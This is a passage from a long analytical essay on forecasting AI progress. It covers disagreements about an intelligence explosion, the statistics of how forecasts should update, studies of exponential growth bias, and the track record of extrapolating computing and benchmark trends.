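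METR's two authors don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A forecaster can agree with them and still doubt that an explosion will happen, because any one bottleneck might be enough to stop it. If five independent obstacles each had a one-in-four chance of doing so, the chance of getting past all of them would be only about 24%. The true chance is higher, because real obstacles are not independent and AI might find ways around some of them. Still, someone could arrive at a figure like Erdil's this way without being convinced that any particular obstacle will stop an explosion.

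### From checkable tasks to everything else

AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. If AI research is mostly this kind of task, automated researchers could make rapid progress on it without getting much better at running a company or fixing a roof. The superhuman AI researcher would then arrive early and the broader milestones much later.

Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. Suppose r is 1.2 and β is 0.5, as in the top row of the first table, so that software's growth rate rises by about 0.1% for every 1% improvement in software. Suppose also that the effect of better software on broad abilities weakens by 0.2% for every 1% improvement. The growth rate of broad abilities then falls by about 0.1% for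 each 1% improvement in software, even though software's own growth is speeding up.

So far, the economy looks more like the narrow case. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three. The survey is better evidence about how long AI takes to change the economy than about what AI can do. Firms adopt new technology slowly, so it would probably have found small effects even if AI's abilities were already quite broad.

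Narrow progress might become broad in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Kokotajlo expects accelerated research to produce AI that can learn quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience. Such AI could then learn hard-to-check work much as people do, without an automatic grader for every task.

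Breadth of ability may also matter less than it seems. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows AI down. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. If so, an AI that has never handled a physical object could change the world dramatically without reaching the milestones in the AI Impacts surveys.

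Erdil doubts there will be an explosion, but he expects AI to have a wide range of abilities by 2027. He predicts that it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Video games differ enormously, so a system that could beat any of them would have to be versatile. Yet his median date for full automation is thirteen years later. He apparently expects AI to spread to many kinds of work soon, but to take much longer to reach the rest.

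### How far evidence has narrowed the gap

Erdil and Kokotajlo had already compared forecasts in *AI timelines*, a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra from 2023. They discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, but Erdil's median for full automation, which sounds at least as demanding as the 2023 milestone, is now 2040. The gap between them has shrunk from 36 years to about 13, almost entirely because Erdil moved his date earlier.

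Some of that movement is to be expected given the evidence. A later commenter on the dialogue thought that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, but that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive.

Results have also contradicted the forecasts of larger groups. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, and a reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, only two more than earlier models combined. But the forecast was off by years, and the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

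Such results can't settle the dispute about an intelligence explosion. The top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, so some panellists already expected fast progress. A forecaster can also raise a benchmark forecast sharply and still believe that limits on chips or experiments will prevent a runaway acceleration. To raise his probability of a software-only singularity from 10–20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four to nine times as likely if one is coming as if one is not. Another high score on a coding test would not provide that evidence, because he expects rapid progress on such tests either way.

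Measurements inside AI companies would be more informative. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its research budget between people and computing, and how AI performs against people in randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues propose an expensive experiment, which would give research teams random amounts of labour and computation, and a much cheaper survey, in which research managers would estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone gave nearly as much speedup as doubling both, Kokotajlo's expectation of an explosion would become more plausible. If it gave almost none, a company that automated all its researchers could still be held back by a shortage of chips.

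## Why a judgement of "unlikely" can give way within a year

Erdil and Kokotajlo may not settle their dispute for years, but a forecaster's probability for a given deadline can change much faster. Someone who calls superintelligence unlikely within two years may call it likely a year later, for any of three reasons. When growth is exponential, a shorter doubling time or the passing of a year can move the deadline from the edge of the forecaster's range of dates to the middle. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so the original estimate may have been too low. Or AI may have improved faster than the forecaster expected.

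### The arithmetic of a deadline

Suppose a forecaster follows some measure of AI progress and thinks it must double about eight more times to reach the threshold for superintelligence. She describes her uncertainty about that number with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true number is between six and ten.

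If the measure doubles every T months, two years contain 24/T doublings. The chance that superintelligence arrives within two years is then

P = Φ((24/T − 8) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Chance of arrival within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 1% |
| 4 months | 6 | 16% |
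| 3 months | 8 | 50% |

METR's time horizon has grown at roughly each of these three rates, depending on whether the measurement starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. A forecaster who decides that the trend since 2024 is a better guide than the trend since 2019 could therefore raise her forecast from 1% to 50% without changing her mind about what superintelligence requires.

The jump is this large because she was fairly confident about the threshold. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the three chances would be 13%, 31% and 50%. Someone who is very unsure about the threshold has to give an early date a reasonable chance from the start, and so revises less when growth speeds up.

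### A moving window and a fixed date

Now suppose the doubling time stays at four months. A year passes, the measure doubles three times, exactly as the forecaster expected, and superintelligence has not arrived. She has learned only that it takes more than three doublings, which she already thought almost certain. The next two years cover the six doublings after that, so her chance of arrival within two years is now

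(Φ(0.5) − Φ(−2.5)) / (1 − Φ(−2.5)) ≈ 69%

It was 16% a year earlier, and nothing has surprised her.

This is a rolling probability, because "within the next two years" refers to a later date each time she says it. On the first day she already gave a 69% chance of arrival within three years, and a year later that same date is two years away. Her chance of arrival by the original two-year deadline, which is a fixed-date probability, has fallen from 16% to 15%, because one of the two years has passed without arrival.

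The table follows her for four years in which superintelligence doesn't arrive. It also includes a more sceptical forecaster, who differs from her only in seeing a 30% chance that the trend will never lead to superintelligence.

| Time passed | Her chance for the next two years | The sceptic's chance for the next two years | Her chance for the original deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 11% | 16% |
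| 6 months | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| 1 year | 69% | 48% | 15% |
| 2 years | 97% | 64% | 0% |
| 3 years | over 99% | 42% | – |
| 4 years | nearly 100% | 5% | – |

The sceptic's probability rises for two years and then falls sharply. By the fourth year the measure has doubled twelve times without superintelligence arriving, and the most likely explanation is that it was the wrong thing to measure. He has held the same opinion throughout, though he may seem to have been carried away and then disappointed to anyone who hears only the yearly announcements. The forecaster in her column leaves no room for the trend to mislead her, so she becomes more and more certain, however long superintelligence fails to arrive.

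Surveys often collect rolling probabilities, meaning the chance that something happens within a set number of years of the survey. Half of the AI Impacts respondents supply them, and the Cybernews poll offered periods such as "within two years". If a later survey gets higher answers to the same question, part of the rise may be because the period now ends on a later date. Converting the answers into calendar dates removes this effect.

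### What a coherent forecaster can expect

A fixed-date probability behaves differently. A coherent forecaster may well expect it to change, but she can't expect it to rise, or to fall.

Suppose she thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be seven months or three, and that new measurements will soon show which. Her chance of arrival within two years should be about 26%, the average of 1% (for seven months) and 50% (for three). The measurements will then move it to one of those two figures, a large change either way, but the possible rise and the possible fall balance. If she already expected the measurements to show three months, she should have started close to 50%. Today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

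Coherence limits how often a forecast can make a large jump. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that a coherent forecaster can move from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, she can move from 5% to 50% at most 10% of the time. A single jump of that size doesn't prove that her 5% was too low, but if her 5% estimates regularly rose to 50%, they were too low to begin with. Jumps by different people are weaker evidence of this than they look, because when a hundred forecasters react to the same new model, their jumps are closer to one surprise than to a hundred separate ones.

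Augenblick and Rabin developed a test for excessive movement in forecasts that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast was. If p is the probability, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure either way. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so movement that exceeds this fall on average is excessive.

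Their example uses two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and the probability that both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

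Now suppose a forecaster's probability of superintelligence by 2030 goes from 10% to 40%, down to 15% and then up to 45%. The movement adds up to 0.24, while her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.25. This suggests that her forecasts may be incoherent, but a few swings like that are not enough to show it. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin need a total movement of about 2.7 to reject coherence with 95% confidence, which would take thirty swings of 30 percentage points each.

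The test works much better on many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. On the sports-betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers removed very short-lived price changes. AI forecasts could well contain a similar amount of excess movement, though nobody seems to have measured it.

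Most published AI forecasts are in a form that the test can't use. Many forecasters give only a central date, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of reported averages, however erratic, is enough to show that a forecaster is incoherent. A change of five years may be large for a forecaster who was nearly sure of the date and trivial for one whose distribution covers a century. Their proof is about expected values, but median years have the same problem. Probabilities for a rolling window don't work either, because each answer is about a different deadline.

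In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most news about AI, such as a gain of a few points on one benchmark, is weak evidence about superintelligence. Forecasters may therefore overreact to individual releases and still revise their forecasts too little when something happens that they had thought nearly impossible.

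### Underestimating exponential growth

So far the forecaster has done her sums correctly, but many people get them wrong when they judge growth by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five steps later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. 90% of participants gave less than half of that.

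The participants continued the series as if it grew by a constant factor, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. For the series above, a fifth of the exponent gives a factor of about 1.2 per step instead of 2.7, which would bring 148 to only about 400 after five more steps. The title of a follow-up study by Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, gives its main result. A forecaster who relies on intuition may therefore gain little from watching the trend for longer.

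Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors in extrapolating exponential growth when it was presented as shrinking numbers instead of growing ones. About a quarter of those who saw shrinking numbers extrapolated them correctly. For AI, this suggests showing forecasters how quickly the cost of a given ability falls instead of how quickly ability per dollar rises.

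The bias is also linked to how people borrow and save. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked how much someone would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because each instalment reduces the debt and the borrower owes the full $1,000 for only the first month. Households that underestimated the rate by more also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for a long list of household characteristics. The survey data can't show by themselves that the bias caused this behaviour.

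The coronavirus pandemic let researchers study the bias with real growth that people had good reason to care about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They had roughly the right idea of the size of the outbreak but thought its growth was close to linear.

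In the third study, participants learned the current number of infections and that it was doubling every three days. They then predicted the number 15 days later. That is five doublings, so the correct answer was 32 times the current number. Half the participants answered immediately. The other half had the same information but first estimated the number on four dates in between, each one doubling apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher.

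Experience of the pandemic doesn't seem to have rid people of the bias. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the experiment with German students, a group they chose as unlikely to make the mistake. By then it was November 2020, and the virus had been in the news for most of a year. They still found a similarly strong bias, although a short explanation reduced it.

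How people see the data matters more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants extrapolated 20 charts each. They badly underestimated growth on ordinary scales, especially when the charted epidemic was well advanced, but came close to the right values on logarithmic ones. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a smaller bias when people receive a doubling time instead of a percentage growth rate. Knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

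The same study found a related mistake. Participants estimated how many cases there would be at a high growth rate and at a low one, and also how many cases slowing the growth would prevent. The last answer should equal the difference between the other two. Depending on how the researchers described the growth, 66% or 76% of participants gave a smaller number, so they underestimated the effect of changing the growth rate even by their own figures. A forecaster who hears that a doubling time has fallen from seven months to three could easily make the same mistake when estimating a deadline.

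### Does this apply to experts?

The participants in these studies were mostly members of the public or students, so the results may not apply to AI forecasters. The evidence on mathematical training is mixed. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, cites findings of the bias even among people with advanced mathematical education. But Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that those who knew more mathematics were less biased. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, an experiment by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers, although they could earn money by doing well.

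Method probably matters more than training. Someone who counts the remaining doublings and multiplies by the doubling time, or who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, can't make this mistake even if their intuition is poor. A researcher who fills in a survey quickly may do neither.

A forecast below the exponential trend may be reasonable. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most exponential growth eventually runs into limits, so an S-curve may describe the long run better. In the experiments, such an answer counts as wrong because the question specifies exponential growth, but nobody can be sure of that for AI. A forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or electricity in 2028 has a good reason to predict less than the trend.

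Some answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026 still look like exponential growth bias. The panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that the best AI completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. If it grew by the same number of hours every month, it would reach eight hours around September 2028. But the institute reports that the median expert gave it only even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030.

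The median superforecaster expected a horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, which is close to the straight line. The median member of the public expected three hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2037. On that forecast, the horizon would take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight, after doubling in eight months.

These figures don't prove that anyone made a mistake. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and the panel may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. But the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 takes at least two years, more than three times as long as the doubling the experts expected during 2026. The institute could find out more by using Lammers and colleagues' method and asking half of the panel to forecast the horizon at the end of each year until 2030 before naming a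 date for reaching eight hours.

### How short-range AI forecasts have turned out

The panel's forecast for 2026 also looked likely to prove too low almost immediately. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. That was already above the public's median for the end of the year and within half an hour of both other groups' medians. The survey stayed open for another three days, so a few panellists may have known the result when they answered.

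Forecasters had been too cautious before. In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on risks to humanity. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the forecasters worked in teams and had incentives to predict accurately and to make arguments that improved other people's predictions. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

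One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so this one result is only weak evidence that the specialists forecast badly. It reflects worse on the superforecasters, whose forecast implied odds of more than 40 to 1 against.

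The tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and on two tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension. In 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks, including MATH, from a separate group of professional forecasters. Within a year, the best MATH score was far above what they had thought likely.

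The small size of the test partly excuses the standing panel's mistake about hard programming problems, where GPT-5.2 reached the experts' median for 2030 almost at once. The test, LiveCodeBench Pro, had only 15 such problems, and according to a reader's comment, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved just one, or 7%. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A different set of 15 could easily have produced a smaller miss. However, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the final answer can't fall below 33%, because the question counts the best score so far.

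Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress too. Steinhardt's forecasters expected more progress than there was in making image-recognition systems resistant to deliberately altered pictures. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a worker in a clothing shop. That date passed without one, and even Erdil's forecast for laundry-folding robots is 2027. The overestimates concern reliability and physical work, while the underestimates mostly concern questions whose answers a computer can check. Overestimates may also get less attention, because a new record makes news, while a robot's continued inability to do a task does not.

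The record therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that forecasters have repeatedly been too pessimistic about how soon language models would pass difficult written tests. The evidence even for this is weaker than the number of benchmarks suggests. MATH, the Olympiad and the programming problems all measure progress in closely related systems, so if that progress is faster than expected, forecasters will be wrong about all of them together.

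### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Several of the tournament's teams anticipated the problem in their written summaries of their arguments. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Another agreed that AI in particular domains had progressed much faster than experts predicted, but objected that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". Some forecasters extended recent trends, while others pointed out that many optimistic predictions had failed since the field began.

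How far a surprising test result should move a date for superintelligence depends on how closely the two are connected. Take a forecaster who in 2022 thought there were two possible worlds, and gave the fast one a 7% chance. In the fast world, AI had a 20% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and in the slow world only 1%. Together these give about 2.3%, the same as the superforecasters. When AI does win gold, Bayes' rule raises the chance that she is in the fast world from 7% to

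(0.07 × 0.20) / (0.07 × 0.20 + 0.93 × 0.01) ≈ 60%

Suppose also that the measure of progress towards superintelligence doubles every three months in the fast world and every seven months in the slow one. If superintelligence is eight doublings away, give or take two, it has a 50% chance of arriving within two years in the fast world and a 1% chance in the slow one. The Olympiad result would raise her estimate of the chance of arrival within two years from just under 5% to about 30%. One mathematics contest would have moved her from "very unlikely" to "quite possible" without any error in her reasoning.

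But a sceptic could say that success at the Olympiad depends mainly on how well companies train their models on mathematics, and is weak evidence of progress in other areas. If gold was only twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, the same result raises the chance of the fast world from 7% to about 13%, and the chance of superintelligence within two years to only 7 or 8%. Both forecasters are equally surprised by the medal but disagree about what it is evidence of, and more benchmark results of the same kind won't settle that disagreement.

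Forecasters' long-range views have moved much less than benchmark scores. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. A later target date can't explain the rise, because both surveys asked about 2040. Individuals often moved much further than the average. Over the same nine months of progress, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much.

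## What goes wrong when trends in computing are extrapolated

Drawing a straight line on a logarithmic chart helps forecasters avoid underestimating exponential growth, but only if the growth continues and the line tracks the right quantity. People have drawn such lines for computing since the 1960s, and some held for half a century while others failed within a few years.

### A trend can change its slope

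In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least a decade, in a passage reproduced by WikiChip. The prediction came true, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, but by 1975 Moore expected the trend to slow.

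In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in the number of components on a chip into its causes. The number had doubled every year since 1959, an increase of about 65,000-fold. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines let designers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together accounted for a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", which included wasting less of the chip's surface on gaps and wiring. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because one new kind of memory chip was already packed almost as tightly as possible. He concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components would double only about every two years.

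His figures roughly support this. A 65,000-fold increase is 16 doublings, one for each year from 1959 to 1975. Larger chips and finer lines account for only 9.3 of those doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

Our World in Data reports that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century. A forecast that continued Moore's 1965 rate, a doubling every year, past 1975 would have been too high by a factor of about 32 in 1985 and about 1,000 in 1995. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that people have described Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" for companies, given that Moore changed it after ten years.

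Many people also took Moore's law to mean that computers would keep getting faster. For about three decades they did, thanks to a second regularity, Dennard scaling, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches each second. If engineers make every dimension smaller by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor, C and V both fall by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power therefore falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, the chip runs faster without producing more heat. Moore had already seen this possibility in 1965, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law*.

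Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. At lower voltages the tiny transistors leaked too much current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer reduce voltage in step with size, and faster chips would have overheated. The fastest mainstream processors of 2004 ran at just under 4 gigahertz. If speeds had kept doubling roughly every two years, as they did in the 1990s, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2014, but they were still at a little over 4. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

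A forecaster who assumed that processor speed would keep rising with transistor counts would have predicted the counts correctly but overestimated speed by a factor of nearly 30. The slowdown in speed did little to hold back AI, because neural networks consist largely of calculations that many processors can do at the same time.

### An early S-curve looks exponential

Moore could see a limit coming because he knew what caused the growth, but he could not have seen it from the growth figures alone. When a quantity on a standard S-curve reaches a given percentage of its limit, it is that same percentage below the exponential it started on, and its growth rate has fallen by that percentage too. The table shows this for a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

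| Share of the limit reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months |

A measurement that could be wrong by a factor of two can't reveal a shortfall of less than 50% from an exponential trend. By the time the shortfall is that large, the extrapolated trend would already have reached the limit. A forecaster with one such measurement would therefore discover the limit at about the time they had expected to pass it. A long series of measurements gives earlier warning, but most AI measures have only a few years of data.

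This problem affected one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasters extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. They used an S-curve with an assumed limit of 2.0, and reported that any limit between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar results. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal points out that all of these limits are above 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. When titotal used a computer to fit the limit, the result was barely above the latest score. titotal didn't believe that result either, because early data can't determine where an S-curve will level off.

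### The measured quantity may be the wrong one

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. In the late 1950s they had also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Their programs had made progress on problems with exact rules and few possible moves at each step. Most jobs aren't like that, and in 1985 machines still had great difficulty with things any child can do, such as recognising everyday objects in a cluttered room. Most of the people Michie polled in 1972 were much more cautious than Simon.

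The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing speed, which is easier to measure. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work, then scaled the result up to estimate that the whole brain's work required about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

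The hardware arrived early. In 2003, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that cost about $5 million and exceeded ten trillion calculations a second. By 2017, graphics cards costing less than $1,000 could match that speed. Neither came close to human intelligence, partly because Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a brain, and developing an intelligent system takes far more. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken the Virginia Tech machine nearly 1,000 years.

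In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. He allowed extra time for software and expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, largely because scientists would have scanned the brain and copied its methods. A graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2020 managed roughly 3 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, a few hundred times fewer than he predicted. Nobody has copied a brain, and language models learn from text instead. Cheaper computing did drive progress, as Kurzweil said it would, and his 2029 date no longer looks extreme, though it would be only weak evidence for his method if it proved right.

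### Growth may rest on spending

Moore's way of splitting a trend into its causes also works for AI. In John Crox's comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about three, so the amount of computation grew about 3.6-fold. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing has historically fallen by around 30% a year, so the same money buys 1.4 times as much each year. Most of the remaining factor of 2.5 presumably comes from higher spending.

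Spending can't keep growing like that for long. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $100 billion in five years and $1.5 trillion in eight. If spending levelled off and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow about 4.3-fold a year, doubling every 5.7 months instead of every 3.5. The slowdown could be worse if better algorithms also depend on more computation. Computing doesn't always get cheaper, either. Todd reports that its price rose by about 30% over four months in early 2026, the first sharp increase.

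An older rule links progress to production instead of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law can be written as

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast costs fall. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%.

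Moore's law here means that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. As long as cumulative production grows exponentially, the two laws predict the same curve, but their predictions differ once annual production stops growing. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every year and annual production then stays constant. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the third eight. Wright's law therefore predicts that costs will fall more and more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

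In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several alternatives using the cost histories of dozens of technologies. According to the summary in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. One would expect this if production of most of these technologies grew fairly steadily. The comparison therefore gives little guidance about what would happen if spending on AI levelled off.

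### How the error grows with the horizon

Even a trend that never breaks becomes less certain the further ahead one looks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out by how much. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per year and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so after a lucky year, the next year starts from the new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

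A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. The first is the new shocks along the way, whose variances add up to τσ². The second is that the forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the average change over the past m years. That estimate has a variance of σ²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies it by τ, it adds τ²σ²/m. The total is

error variance ≈ σ² (τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this is the standard error, which the table gives in multiples of σ.

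| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 20 years of data | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

When a trend is fitted to only five years of data, most of the error in a long-range forecast comes from not knowing the trend's slope. More data reduces that error, but future shocks add error that more data can't remove.

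How much this matters for a date depends on the size of σ relative to μ. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.50 and σ at 0.24 for the cost of transistors, and −0.10 and 0.15 for the cost of solar modules. In a ten-year forecast based on 20 years of data, the standard error is a factor of about 2.5 for transistors and 1.8 for solar modules. But transistor costs fall so quickly that the larger error corresponds to less than two years of progress, while the error for solar modules corresponds to nearly six.

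In practice the errors are larger than in the table. The forecaster also has to estimate σ, which doubles the expected squared error when only five yearly changes are available. The shocks also aren't independent, since good years tend to follow good years, and this roughly doubles the squared error again. A ten-year forecast from five years of data then has a standard error of about 11 times the estimated σ.

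Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on 53 technologies. For each past year, they extrapolated from the previous five years of data and compared the results with what happened, producing over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for correlation between shocks, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as their model predicted. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Forecasts based on more years of data were more accurate, at least up to 16 years.

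The test slightly favored extrapolation because it left out 13 of the original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster near the start of that record couldn't have known which ones to leave out.

The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, with σ about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so its yearly improvement is about 2.1 in natural log units and its σ would be about 1.6. A forecast three years ahead from three years of data would then be uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way, or nearly two years of progress. This estimate is very rough because none of the 53 technologies improved even half as fast.

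### Fitting a new slope to the latest points

Forecasters who use only the newest data when progress seems to speed up can mistake one unusual result for a faster trend. Suppose a time horizon has doubled every four months for three years, and the latest model's happens to be twice as long as the trend predicts. Measured from the first point to the last, the doubling time is 3.6 months over the full three years, three months over the last year, and 2.4 months over the last six months. Extending the six-month figure for two more years gives ten doublings instead of six, which overstates growth by a factor of 16.

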